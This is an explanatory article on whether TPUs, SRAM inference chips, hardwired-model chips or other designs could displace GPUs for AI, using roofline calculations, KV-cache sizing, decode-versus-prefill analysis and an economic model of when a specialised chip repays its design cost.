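# Could another chip or algorithm displace the GPU in AI? The evidence, and how past computing transitions unfolded

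## What GPUs do in AI, and what it would mean to displace them

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units that work at the same time. Engineers first built them for video games, where a chip can compute the colour of each point on the screen separately. Neural network arithmetic can also be split into many separate calculations, and GPUs now do most of the world's AI computing. The American company Nvidia sells most of them. Industry estimates put its share of high-end data-centre chips at around 80% (Koh 2026, *Why is Nvidia king of the AI chip hill*).

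Other chips can do the same arithmetic, and several companies sell or rent out chips that do little else. Whether one of them could make the GPU a poor choice depends on an AI model's hardware requirements.

### The arithmetic of a language model

A large language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It converts each token into a list of several thousand numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. The layers multiply the list by large tables of numbers called matrices, whose entries are the model's weights. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed during inference, when the finished model serves users. Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* describes the transformer, the standard design for language models, as a sequence of matrix multiplications with lighter operations in between.

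Multiplying a list of 8,000 numbers by a matrix with 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns takes 64 million multiply-and-add steps. No product depends on any other, so a chip can compute as many of them at once as it has units for. A model that uses all of its 70 billion weights for every token needs about 70 billion such steps per token. Training a frontier model takes on the order of 10^25 steps, according to Peake.

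Attention, the part of each layer that relates tokens to one another, adds a complication. For every token the layer computes three shorter lists: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of the current token with the keys of all earlier tokens, and uses the scores to mix their values together. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the text grows, so the system computes them once and stores them. This store is the KV cache. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, give its size for one user, with numbers stored in two bytes each:

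$$\text{cache size in bytes} = 2 \cdot L \cdot h_{kv} \cdot d_{\text{head}} \cdot n \cdot 2$$

Here *L* is the number of layers, *h* the number of separate key-and-value sets per layer, *d* the length of each key or value, and *n* the number of tokens so far. The first 2 accounts for keys and values, and the last is the two bytes that store each number. Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers, 8 sets per layer and a length of 128, so its cache takes about 330 kilobytes per token. Its weights take 140 gigabytes. By Patel and Singh's figures, one user's cache takes 1.3 gigabytes at about 4,000 tokens and 42.9 gigabytes at about 128,000. Llama 2 70B does not support the longer length, but newer models of the same shape do.

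### One request, from prompt to answer

A user sends a prompt of 4,000 tokens and gets an answer of 500. The work falls into two stages.

In the first, prefill, the system processes the whole prompt in a single pass. It stacks the 4,000 lists into a matrix and multiplies that by each weight matrix in turn, so it reads the weights from memory only once for all 4,000 tokens. The pass fills the KV cache and produces the first token of the answer.

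The other 499 tokens come from decode. Each depends on the one before, so the system has to run 499 more passes in sequence, each handling one new token. Every pass still reads all the weights and the whole cache, but it multiplies a matrix by a single list of numbers rather than by another matrix, as in prefill. Memory speed now limits the speed of decode more than the number of arithmetic units does.

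Operators recover part of the loss by batching, which means running the decode steps of many users together. *FlashAccel* (2026), a proposal for a new kind of memory, explains that batching is limited because all requests share the weights but each has its own cache. A batch of ten users with 128,000 tokens each would need one 140-gigabyte copy of Llama's weights and about 430 gigabytes of cache. Prefill gains less from batching because a single long prompt can keep a GPU busy. Serving systems therefore commonly batch decode and run each prefill on its own, as *Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based Sparse KV Storage* (2026) explains. They also keep the cache from earlier turns of a conversation and run prefill only on what is new.

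Training resembles prefill in that thousands of tokens pass through the same weights together, but training adds a second pass, in reverse, to calculate how to adjust those weights. In *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, Ma and Patterson (2026) conclude that a chip that suits training will usually suit prefill too, while decode is a different kind of job. Both work at Google, which makes a rival to the GPU, but they find both GPUs and Google's own chips inefficient at decode.

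### Inside a GPU

Nvidia's current data-centre GPU, Rubin, has 224 streaming multiprocessors, according to the company's *Inside NVIDIA Rubin GPU Architecture* (2026). Each multiprocessor is a block of arithmetic units with its own scheduler and a little memory. Programmers can use them to run almost any calculation that splits into parallel pieces, and they mostly do so through CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform.

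Each multiprocessor also contains four Tensor Cores, which only multiply small matrices. Nvidia introduced them in 2017, and they now supply nearly all of the chip's speed on AI work. Nvidia's specification sheet for Rubin lists 4,000 trillion operations per second for the 16-bit arithmetic that Tensor Cores do, against 130 trillion for standard 32-bit arithmetic. Some of that thirtyfold gap comes from the shorter numbers, but a buyer who orders a Rubin GPU for AI is still paying largely for matrix multipliers built into a general parallel processor.

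The weights and the KV cache are stored mostly in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor. Rubin has 288 gigabytes of HBM. Nvidia's technical article lists a peak transfer rate of 22 terabytes per second, while its specification sheet lists 19.2. The processor itself has a much smaller amount of SRAM, which is faster but takes up far more silicon per byte.

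The last important part is the links between chips, because large models do not fit on one chip. The weights of a two-trillion-weight model, at one byte each, would fill the memory of seven Rubin GPUs, leaving no room for users' caches. Each chip then holds part of each matrix, and the chips exchange partial results many times per token. Nvidia sells Rubin in racks of 72 GPUs, with a network that lets any GPU in the rack send data to any other.

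### How other chips differ

A central processing unit (CPU), the main chip of an ordinary computer, has far fewer and more elaborate cores than a GPU. The Vera CPU that Nvidia pairs with Rubin has 88. Designers devote much of a CPU's silicon to finishing one chain of instructions quickly, even when it is full of unpredictable decisions. In an AI server, the CPU prepares data and assigns work, while a GPU or another accelerator does the heavy multiplication.

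Google, by contrast, designed its tensor processing unit (TPU) for machine learning from the start. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* classes it as an application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC), a chip built for a narrow set of calculations. At its centre is a systolic array, a square grid of multiply-and-add cells. The chip loads weights into the grid and holds them there while the numbers for each token flow across it. Each cell multiplies the number it receives by its own weight, adds the running sum from the cell above and passes the result down, so intermediate sums never travel back to memory. According to *How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of an online textbook by engineers at Google DeepMind, the grid measured 128 by 128 cells for several generations and 256 by 256 in the sixth.

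According to the same chapter, a single small control unit in the TPU directs 2,048 ordinary arithmetic units and four of these grids. This leaves more silicon for arithmetic but makes the chip poor at calculations whose next step depends on the data. TPUs also connect to one another differently. In most versions, each chip links only to its four or six nearest neighbours. This arrangement is cheap and extends to thousands of chips, but data bound for a distant chip has to pass through many others.

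In April 2026, Google announced that it had split the TPU into two chips, the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference, though either can do both jobs. The differences listed in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) correspond closely to the two stages of a request. The 8i has about a fifth less peak arithmetic throughput than the 8t, but a third more HBM, about a third more HBM bandwidth, and three times the on-chip SRAM. Its network also cuts the longest route between any two of 1,024 chips from 16 hops to seven.

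Some chips serve inference only. Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX is a rack of 256 processors that keeps a model's weights in SRAM. Nvidia puts the rack's total at 128 gigabytes, or half a gigabyte per processor. Before a model runs, a compiler assigns every data transfer to a specific clock cycle, so the processors don't have to coordinate the order of transfers during the run. The drawback is limited memory. The whole rack could not hold Llama 2 70B in 16-bit form, which would fit easily on one Rubin GPU.

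SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) reports that the Toronto start-up Taalas builds the weights of one model into its chips' transistors, so the chips do not load weights at all. Each new model therefore needs a new chip, which Taalas says it can deliver within two months of receiving the model.

### Where the GPU ends

The meaning of "displacing the GPU" depends on whether a TPU counts as a different kind of chip, and specialists disagree. GPUs now include matrix units that do the same job as a TPU's grid, and both chips rely on HBM. Ma and Patterson treat GPUs and TPUs as one class of machine with the same weaknesses. Patel and Singh classify the TPU as a custom ASIC, along with Groq's chips and Cerebras's dinner-plate-sized processors. If a laboratory moves its models from Nvidia's GPUs to Google's TPUs, it has left the GPU behind under Patel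 and Singh's classification, while Ma and Patterson's grouping would make the move little more than a change of supplier.

Here, a GPU means any chip whose many multiprocessors can run general parallel programs, so AMD's data-centre chips count as well as Nvidia's. A TPU is a specialised chip, and a move from GPUs to TPUs is a change of architecture. The distinction matters in practice. *How to Scale Your Model* (Austin, Douglas, Frostig and colleagues, 2025), the textbook mentioned above, calls TPUs inherently less flexible than GPUs and points out that chip designers have to bet on what algorithms will look like two or three years ahead. A buyer of specialised chips takes on part of that risk. Moving to TPUs is still a much smaller change than moving to chips that hold a single model or compute with light, so evidence that TPUs can win business from GPUs is very little help in judging whether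 those chips could.

### What "suboptimal" means

Peak speed is a bad guide to which chip is better. A Rubin GPU has roughly three to four times the peak 4-bit arithmetic rate of a TPU 8t, depending on which Nvidia figure is used, but a useful comparison also needs each chip's price, its power draw and the share of its peak speed that a real model can use. Ma and Patterson make the same complaint about decode, where a giant chip with a high arithmetic rate may perform no better than a modest one. They prefer to divide realistic performance by total cost of ownership (the chip plus the power, cooling and building it needs over its life), by average power or by carbon emissions.

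A GPU is suboptimal for a job if other available hardware produces tokens at a lower cost, with answers of the same quality and at the same speed. Quality must be the same because a smaller model, or one with its weights rounded to fewer bits, is cheaper to run on any chip but may give worse answers. Speed matters because chips serve users in batches, and a larger batch lowers the cost of each token but makes each user wait longer for the next one. A chip that looks expensive at 50 tokens per second for each user may be the cheapest at 1,000, or the only one that can reach that speed.

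Where power is scarce, a GPU is also suboptimal if another chip produces more tokens per unit of electricity. Nvidia's specification sheet is based on 40,000 Rubin GPUs in a 100-megawatt site, or 2.5 kilowatts per GPU including the supporting equipment. If the operator of such a site cannot get more power, it earns more by producing more tokens with the power it has, and may sensibly pay extra for a chip that does so.

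Chip sellers also advertise with these measures, using workloads they choose themselves. Nvidia promotes Rubin by cost per million tokens and tokens per megawatt. In July 2026, AMD claimed up to 30% more inference tokens per dollar for its Helios racks than for the competition.

### Four outcomes

A suboptimal chip can keep selling for years if customers have written their software for it or cannot get enough of the alternatives. When buyers do switch, the result can take several forms.

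- Change of supplier: buyers go on ordering GPUs, but from a different company.
- Division of labour: buyers order GPUs for some of the work and another kind of chip for the rest.
- Absorption: GPU makers take over the rival design, by copying it or by buying the company, and sell it as part of their own product.
- Replacement: buyers stop ordering GPUs for the job and order something else.

Anthropic's plan to deploy up to two gigawatts of AMD GPUs is an example of the first, at least for the orders that would otherwise have gone to Nvidia. The next two can happen together. Nvidia absorbed Groq's design through a deal that Peake puts at $20 billion, and now sells it for use beside its GPUs. In one arrangement, Rubin runs prefill and passes the KV cache to the Groq processors, which do the decoding. Jon Peddie Research's *Groq 3 LPX accelerates agentic inference* notes that Nvidia does not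 present the new rack as a replacement for the old one. In August 2026 AMD agreed to buy Taalas, and it similarly plans to combine Taalas's chips with its GPUs. The Tensor Core is an older, less noticeable example of absorption, in which the product kept its name.

GPUs could also lose market share while their sales grow. Ma and Patterson cite projections that annual sales of inference chips will grow four- to sixfold over the next five to eight years. If the market quadrupled and GPUs lost half their share, GPU sales would still double.

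Several kinds of evidence help show which of these outcomes is likely. Calculations from chip specifications give an upper limit on what a GPU can do with a given model, and economic models estimate when a better-fitted chip would repay its design cost. Earlier upheavals in computing show how such contests went, though there have been few and none was quite like this one. Benchmarks measure existing chips, while training experiments and laboratory prototypes test algorithms and devices that may need years of further work. Software tests, purchase records and forecasts bear on whether customers would switch to something better if it were on sale.

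## Calculations of where GPUs waste capacity

A GPU's specification sheet lists how fast the chip can calculate and how fast it can fetch data from memory. These two numbers, along with a few facts about the model, are enough to estimate roughly how much of the GPU's arithmetic hardware sits idle. Most of it is idle during decode, but very little is idle during prefill.

### The roofline model

Engineers usually make this estimate with the roofline model, which *GQLA* (2026), a paper on a more compact form of attention, credits to Williams and colleagues (2009). The model assumes that a chip calculates and fetches data at the same time, so whichever takes longer sets the pace:

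$$\text{attainable speed} = \min(P,\; B \cdot I)$$

Here *P* is the chip's peak arithmetic rate, *B* is its memory bandwidth, and *I* is the job's arithmetic intensity, the number of calculations the chip does for each byte it fetches. On a graph of speed against intensity, the limit rises in a straight line until intensity reaches *P/B*, then stays flat. A job below that intensity is memory-bound, so extra arithmetic units would not speed it up, while a job above it is compute-bound and would not benefit from extra bandwidth.

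To place decode on this graph, we can take a layer whose weights form a matrix of *N* rows and *K* columns, at two bytes per weight, and a batch of *M* users who each need one token. The chip reads 2*NK* bytes and does 2*MNK* calculations, counting each multiplication and addition separately, as specification sheets do. The intensity is therefore *M* calculations per byte, or one for each user in the batch, as *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) points out.

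GPUs need far more than that. In the table below, the V100 and A100 figures come from the online notes *Memory-Bound Inference*, the H100 figures from *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026), the B200 figures from Patel and Singh, and the Rubin figures from Nvidia's specification sheet.

| GPU | Peak 16-bit rate (trillion calculations per second) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Calculations per byte at the corner |
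|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 125 | 0.90 | 139 |
| A100 | 312 | 2.00 | 156 |
| H100 NVL | 835 | 3.9 | 214 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 8.0 | 281 |
| Rubin | 4,000 | 19.2 | 208 |

About 280 users have to share each reading of the weights to keep a B200's Tensor Cores busy, twice as many as on a V100. With one user, the Tensor Cores could be busy less than half a percent of the time. Rubin seems to reverse the trend only because Nvidia put most of its arithmetic into shorter number formats. At 8 bits, Rubin does 17,500 trillion calculations per second, or 911 for each byte it can fetch. Each byte holds a whole weight and supports two calculations per user, so the chip needs about 456 users.

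Prefill avoids this problem because a prompt of 4,000 tokens has the same effect as a batch of 4,000 users, which raises the intensity into the thousands. The same is true of training, and neither has to reread a growing cache for every new token. Measurements agree with the calculation. According to *RPU* (2026), a proposal for a decode chip, an H100 draws 90% of its rated power during prefill. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026) reports a more direct test on an H200, in which a lower clock speed slowed the matrix multiplications of prefill, while those of decode waited on memory at any clock speed.

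US export rules also created something close to a natural experiment when Nvidia made the H20 for China, cutting the H100's arithmetic throughput to about 15% and keeping memory bandwidth the same or slightly higher. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) calculates that this lowers the roofline corner, the arithmetic intensity below which memory bandwidth limits speed, to an eighth of the H100's. Decode at realistic batch sizes still falls below that corner, and the paper cites deployment reports in which the H20 decodes about as fast as flagship chips. An H100 buyer could therefore do without most of the chip's arithmetic throughput for decode, though the H20 is weak at prefill.

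### A 70-billion-weight model on one GPU

A dense model with 70 billion weights takes 70 gigabytes at 8 bits per weight, which fits in Rubin's 288 gigabytes of memory. The GPU has to read all 70 gigabytes to produce one token for one user. At 22 terabytes per second, the higher of Nvidia's two bandwidth figures, this takes 3.2 milliseconds, which caps the speed at about 310 tokens per second. At the lower figure, 19.2 terabytes per second, the cap is about 274. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, had reported that memory suppliers were struggling to meet the 22-terabyte target and that the first units would probably reach closer to 20.

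At peak rate, the calculations for the same token take 8 microseconds, while reading the weights takes 3,650. Faster arithmetic would therefore make no noticeable difference to the user, but smaller weights would. Patel and Singh note that going from 16 bits to 4 raises the speed ceiling fourfold, about as much as memory bandwidth grew over the two GPU generations from the A100 to the B200.

Batching raises total output, but the memory fills up before the arithmetic units are fully used. For a model with the shape of Llama 2 70B and an 8-bit cache, a user with 4,000 tokens of context needs about 0.67 gigabytes. The weights leave 218 gigabytes free, enough for about 325 such users. Each decode step then reads the entire memory, which takes 15 milliseconds, so each user gets about 67 tokens per second. The GPU produces about 21,700 tokens per second in total, 79 times its output when serving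 a single user. The arithmetic takes only 2.8 of the 15 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units are still idle four-fifths of the time.

At 128,000 tokens of context, only ten users fit. Each still gets about 67 tokens per second, but total output drops to about 670 and the arithmetic units are busy 2% of the time.

More memory would not solve this problem, because each added user brings another cache for the chip to read. With *W* bytes of weights, *C* bytes of cache per user and *b* users, the intensity at 8 bits is

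$$I = \frac{b\,(2W + gC)}{W + bC}, \qquad \text{which approaches } \frac{2W}{C} + g \text{ as } b \text{ grows.}$$

The constant *g* is the number of calculations per byte of cache. Llama 2 70B computes 64 queries per token in each layer but only eight sets of keys and values, so eight queries use each stored number, and *g* is 16. The ceiling is about 225 calculations per byte at 4,000 tokens and about 22 at 128,000, while Rubin needs 911. *WaveFront Decoding* (2026) reaches a similar result for a family of models that pass each token through the same layers repeatedly. Its ceilings are 5 to 22 times lower than what a B200 and an older workstation GPU need, and only contexts under about 200 tokens would raise them enough.

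Users whose prompts begin with the same text, such as a company's standing instructions to a chatbot, are an exception. Yi, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined four records of real requests in *PAT* and found that 52% to 75% of cached tokens came from such shared beginnings. Serving systems already store the shared text only once, but common attention software still reads it again for each user. On two of the workloads, it read between 4.3 and 8.7 times as much as necessary. Yi and colleagues cut attention time by about half by grouping users who share a beginning. Software therefore causes some of the apparent waste, though users still don't share the text of their own documents and conversations.

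Sharing each read of the weights among users is harder for mixture-of-experts models, which run each token through only some of their weights. DeepSeek-V3 divides most of its layers into 256 blocks called experts, and each token uses eight of them per layer. With 32 users, the average expert handles one token, so the chip reads that expert's weights for a single user. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025) puts the resulting intensity at about 8 calculations per byte at a context of 1,000 tokens, compared with 59 for the dense Llama 3 70B. A service needs 32 times as many simultaneous users to share expert weights as well as a dense model shares its own, though the largest providers may have that many.

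### The same model in SRAM

A Groq 3 chip can read its half-gigabyte of SRAM at 150 terabytes per second, according to Nvidia. The 70-gigabyte model needs 140 of these chips to hold its weights, not counting any user's cache. Each chip reads its share of the weights in 3.3 microseconds.

The speed then depends on how the operator divides the model. If each chip holds a few consecutive pieces, a token passes through the chips in turn, and the 140 readings add up to 0.47 milliseconds, which limits the speed to about 2,100 tokens per second. If the operator splits every layer across all the chips, they read at the same time, and the 3.3 microseconds this takes would allow 300,000 tokens per second. No real system could approach that speed, because the chips must combine their partial results several times per layer and wait for each exchange to finish.

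Davies and colleagues assume three exchanges per layer, at 1.5 microseconds each when more than 16 chips take part. Over 80 layers this adds 0.36 milliseconds per token, a hundred times as long as it takes to read the model, and lowers the ceiling to about 2,750 tokens per second. A rack of 72 Rubin GPUs would need about 0.05 milliseconds to read the same model. With the same communication delay it would reach about 2,400 tokens per second, so the SRAM chips' much higher bandwidth would add little speed. If each exchange took 0.2 microseconds, as Davies and colleagues assume for small groups, the SRAM system would reach about 19,000 and the GPUs about 10,000. The case for SRAM therefore depends heavily on a fast network. Nvidia has given each Groq chip 96 direct links to others, and its technical account of the system describes communication between chips as a key bottleneck in any SRAM design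 when the model does not fit on one chip.

The other difficulty is memory capacity. Once the weights are loaded, a full Groq rack's 128 gigabytes leave room for about 86 users at 4,000 tokens each or two at 128,000, while a single Rubin GPU has room for 325 or ten. Nvidia addresses this by splitting each decode step between the two kinds of chip. Rubin GPUs hold the caches and compute attention, Groq chips hold and apply each layer's feed-forward weights, and the two exchange intermediate results for every token. SambaNova, another chip company, puts several kinds of memory behind one processor. According to *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* (2026), its SN40L has SRAM in front of HBM, with a large pool of ordinary memory behind both.

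### How fast decode could get

Davies and colleagues, all four of them at Nvidia, designed their study to find the limits of decode on any hardware, including chips that nobody has built. Their model, LIMINAL, extends the roofline with a term for waiting:

$$T = \max(T_{\text{compute}},\, T_{\text{memory}}) + T_{\text{exposed}}$$

The last term covers exchanges between chips and, for mixture-of-experts models, the delay when one expert gets more than its share of tokens. The model assumes data always arrives from memory on time and software adds no delay. It uses 8-bit weights and never splits a layer across more than 128 chips.

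The study compares five kinds of memory. The baseline chip has HBM3 at 4 terabytes per second. The alternatives are HBM4 at 18, memory stacked directly on the processor at 30, SRAM at 117, and a wafer-sized chip full of SRAM at 2,250. With 128 of the baseline chips and a short context, one user could get about 2,100 tokens per second from Llama 3 70B, 776 from the 405-billion-weight Llama 3, and 661 from DeepSeek-V3. With faster memory, the range is 1,500 to 2,800 tokens per second, even with a 128,000-token context. The first doubling or quadrupling of bandwidth helps a great deal, but later increases help much less because communication takes up a growing share of the time. Davies and colleagues conclude that reaching 10,000 tokens per second would require smaller models, shorter contexts or a way to generate several tokens in parallel.

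Arithmetic speed rarely limits the modelled chips. With small batches, they use no more than 1% of their matrix units, and only a few cases become compute-bound, such as DeepSeek-V3 with many users and short contexts. Apart from the wafer, the chips do at most 2,250 trillion calculations per second. Rubin's 8-bit rate is nearly eight times that, but its bandwidth is only slightly higher than that of the study's HBM4 chip.

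SRAM is still not the better choice in general. For a small model with a short context, the SRAM and wafer designs were nearly ten times less cost-effective than the others when users accepted low speeds. They were competitive only at the highest speeds. If an operator of the baseline chips let the speed of Llama 3 70B fall from 2,059 to 1,913 tokens per second per user, the chips would produce nearly 30 times as many tokens per watt. Davies and colleagues therefore prefer chips with stacked or external DRAM, the ordinary kind of memory from which HBM is also made, because an operator can adapt them to many models and speeds. Their employer's main product is a chip of this kind. However, their power model leaves out the power used for communication between chips, which favours the designs that need the most chips.

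### Changing the memory and the network

Ma and Patterson, at Google, reach a similar diagnosis. They report that the 64-bit arithmetic rate of Nvidia's GPUs grew 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while memory bandwidth grew only 17-fold. The price of HBM per gigabyte also rose by 35% from 2023 to 2025, while an equivalent figure for standard memory fell by almost half from 2022 to 2025, before a surge in demand raised all memory prices in 2026. Ma and Patterson consider SRAM alone insufficient, and note that Groq and Cerebras both had to add external memory when language models became too large for their chips.

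They propose four lines of research. One is high-bandwidth flash, which stacks the flash memory used in solid-state drives the way HBM stacks DRAM. A stack could hold 512 gigabytes, compared with 48 for an HBM4 stack of the same bandwidth, at up to twice the power. Flash wears out with repeated writing and takes microseconds to respond, so it would suit the fixed weights but not a KV cache that changes with every token. Two other proposals bring processors closer to memory, either on separate chips nearby or in a single vertical stack. Placing arithmetic in the base layer of an HBM stack would leave bandwidth unchanged but cut power two- to threefold. Heat is the main obstacle to stacking, but decode has low arithmetic intensity, so the processor can run slowly and stay cool.

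Ma and Patterson's fourth proposal is to shorten network delays, because decode sends small messages often, whereas training exchanges large blocks of data and needs bandwidth. They suggest layouts with fewer hops between chips, switches that add up partial results as they pass through, and processors that store small incoming messages directly in SRAM.

Their paper compares components and does not model a finished chip, so it doesn't estimate how many more tokens per dollar any of these changes would yield. The changes also don't require replacing the GPU, since Nvidia or AMD could attach flash to one or stack memory on it.

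Specialists also disagree about which kind of memory decode needs most. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) argues that customers smaller than the giant cloud companies need a chip with less arithmetic, more memory capacity and lower bandwidth, because HBM and the packaging it requires are in short supply. Davies and colleagues, however, treat high bandwidth as critical. Much of the disagreement is about speed. A service needs high bandwidth to deliver 1,000 tokens per second to each user, but may do better with cheap capacity if it promises only 40.

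### The energy cost of moving data

Fetching a number from memory can take much more energy than calculating with it. Patel and Singh give the figures that engineers commonly cite, 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) to fetch eight bytes from external memory and a few picojoules for a calculation. Those figures describe older chips, with features of about 45 nanometres, and HBM uses much less energy per fetch. Ma and Patterson's rough figures for HBM4, 40 watts at 1,638 gigabytes per second, imply about 24 picojoules per byte, or 195 for eight bytes. *RPU* gives about one picojoule for a 16-bit calculation on a fully occupied H100.

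For the 70-billion-weight model with one user, reading the weights would take about 1.7 joules per token and the arithmetic about 0.14. With 325 users at 4,000 tokens each, memory would take only about 0.02 joules per token and the arithmetic about 0.15. With ten users at 128,000 tokens, memory would take 0.7 and the arithmetic 0.5. These estimates combine figures from different chips, and the arithmetic figure is probably too high for 8-bit numbers. Data movement appears to use most of the energy when batches are small or contexts are long, but only a small share in a busy service with short prompts.

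*RPU* measured an H100 and found that small batches raised the energy per calculation by a factor of 10 to 1,000. The chip drew less than 30% of its rated power on batches of up to 64, so the idle units waste silicon more than electricity.

SRAM on the processor uses roughly a hundredth of the energy of external memory per byte, according to Patel and Singh. However, it leaks current even when nothing reads it. In the simulations in *Prefill vs. Decode Bottlenecks* (2025), larger on-chip buffers raised total energy use, and the time they saved rarely made up for it. Those buffers held 16 to 256 kilobytes and had external memory behind them, so the finding does not apply directly to a chip that replaces external memory.

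### Utilisation, price and software

The ceilings above assume that a chip reads memory at its full rated speed. Davies and colleagues timed one operation from the 405-billion-weight Llama 3 on a real H100, and it took 736 microseconds, compared with the 146 that LIMINAL predicted. They attribute most of the gap to software, including the time it takes to start each small program on the GPU and poor prefetching (loading data before it is needed). LIMINAL also predicted token rates 1.6 to 2.3 times as high as those from a detailed simulator of a commercial chip.

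Fast GPUs seem to waste the largest share of their memory bandwidth. In *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026), an H100 serving a single user reached 27% of its rated bandwidth, while the much smaller L4 reached 81%. The paper attributes the H100's shortfall to the delay before the CPU starts each program. On a large batch, Yi and colleagues' attention software used 92% to 94% of an H100's bandwidth. A rival chip with the same rated bandwidth and less overhead could therefore beat a GPU at single-user decode, but better GPU software could close much of that gap.

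A roofline also leaves out price, and an idle arithmetic unit matters to a buyer only to the extent that it adds to the bill. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* points out that HBM comes bundled with powerful processors, so a customer who needs several GPUs just to hold a large model has to pay for all their arithmetic units as well. A decode chip could leave most of those out, but someone has to pay to design it, and it would be poor at prefill. An operator of GPUs can move them from decode to prefill or training as demand changes, though the value of that flexibility depends on the mix of work. Davies and colleagues report that DeepSeek assigned ten times as many machines to decode as to prefill when serving its V3 model, which would leave plenty of work for a chip that only did decode.

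## Economic models of when a specialised chip pays

Designing a decode chip, or any other specialised chip, has a fixed cost that covers engineers, design software, licences and the masks that print the circuit. This cost is the same for a thousand chips as for a million. GPUs also keep improving, so whatever lead the new chip has will shrink. Thompson and Spanuth (2018), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, combined both effects in one formula, and repeated the main results in a 2021 article of the same title. Their general-purpose chip was the CPU, and they counted GPUs among the specialised chips drawing users away from it. The same formula can treat the GPU as the general-purpose chip.

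### The formula

Suppose a buyer can spend a sum of money on one specialised chip or on a series of general chips, each newer and faster than the last. The money keeps the buyer in general chips for *T* years. The specialised chip wins if it does more computing over those years:

$$P_s\,T \;\ge\; \int_0^T P_u\, e^{rt}\,dt \;=\; P_u\,\frac{e^{rT}-1}{r}$$

Here *P*<sub>s</sub> is the speed of the specialised chip, *P*<sub>u</sub> is the speed of the general chip on sale today, and *r* = ln(1 + λ), where λ is the general chip's yearly improvement in performance per dollar. Dividing both sides by *P*<sub>u</sub>*T* gives the speed advantage that the specialised chip needs:

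$$\frac{P_s}{P_u} \;\ge\; \frac{e^{rT}-1}{rT}$$

The right-hand side is the average speed of general chips over the *T* years, as a multiple of their speed today.

*T* depends on prices. If the specialised chip costs three times as much as a general one, and the buyer replaces general chips every four years, *T* is 12 years. Thompson and Spanuth assume that both kinds of chip cost the same amount κ to make and carry the same percentage markup. They also assume that the maker of the general chip spends as much per chip on fixed costs as on production, which was roughly true of Intel. The general chip then costs 2κ before markup. The specialised chip costs κ plus its share of the design cost *F*, spread over *N* chips. With a replacement cycle of *m* years,

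$$T = m\,\frac{\kappa + F/N}{2\kappa} = \frac{m}{2}\left(1 + \frac{F}{\kappa N}\right)$$

For κ they used $50, from Intel's accounts, and for *m* four years. They set *F* at $30 million, the price of designing for an older manufacturing process; a leading-edge design cost about $80 million in 2018. CPU performance per dollar rose 48% a year in 2000–2004 and 8% a year in 2008–2013, by US government estimates. Thompson and Spanuth calculated how many specialised chips a designer would have had to make in each period:

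| Speed advantage | Chips needed at 48% a year | Chips needed at 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 83,000 | 15,000 |
| 10 times | 167,000 | 27,000 |
| 2 times | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

In the early 2000s, a market of about 83,000 chips could support a specialised design only if it was 100 times faster than a general-purpose chip, but a decade later it needed to be only twice as fast.

The formula probably overstates how much faster a specialised AI chip must be when volumes are small, because AI work can be split across many chips. At 15,000 chips, each specialised chip costs about 20 times as much as a general one, so *T* comes to 82 years, which is much further ahead than buyers plan. A buyer whose work can be split would rather buy 20 general chips at once and run them in parallel. The specialised chip would then need to be about 20 times as fast, not 100.

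### The same formula for AI chips

One estimate of λ comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. It estimates that the performance bought by the average dollar spent on AI chips has risen about 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) finds that 16-bit speed has doubled every 1.43 years since the mid-2000s and release prices every 5.03 years, which together imply that speed per dollar has grown about 41% a year. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, estimates that 16-bit speed has grown 36% a year, without adjusting for price. All three rates are based on peak arithmetic speed, and they are much closer to the CPU's growth in its best years than to its growth during the later slowdown.

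Design costs have also gone up. According to Kowatek's *OpenAI's secret weapon against Nvidia dependence takes shape*, industry experts told Reuters that one version of a chip like OpenAI's could cost as much as $500 million to design, and that software and supporting hardware could double the bill. For κ, Epoch AI's *NVIDIA's B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* supplies a figure for Nvidia's previous generation of GPU. With *m* still at four years, the required speed advantage is as follows:

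| Chips made | λ = 36%, F = $500m | λ = 49%, F = $500m | λ = 66%, F = $500m | λ = 49%, F = $1bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 6.4 | 12.5 | 29 | 160 |
| 50,000 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 4.8 | 7.9 |
| 100,000 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.6 |

Volume matters most below about 100,000 chips. Above that, design cost per chip is small compared with production cost, and whether a specialised chip pays depends mostly on how fast GPUs improve. The largest buyers are well above that volume. RTÉ's *OpenAI taps Broadcom to build its first AI processor* reports a plan for 10 gigawatts of custom chips, which would be about four million chips at the 2.5 kilowatts per chip that Nvidia assumes for Rubin. Even if OpenAI split them across five versions and paid $500 million to design each one, design would add only about $625 per chip.

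The calculation is different for decode, because its speed depends on memory bandwidth. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the size and bandwidth of GPU memory doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. After accounting for rising prices, bandwidth per dollar grew about 7% a year, close to the rate of improvement at which Thompson and Spanuth found that CPUs had become vulnerable to specialised chips. At 7%, a specialised chip needs an advantage of only 1.1 times if 100,000 are made, and only 1.4 times if 20,000 are made. However, the long-run trend may understate the current pace, since Rubin has at least 2.4 times the bandwidth of the B200.

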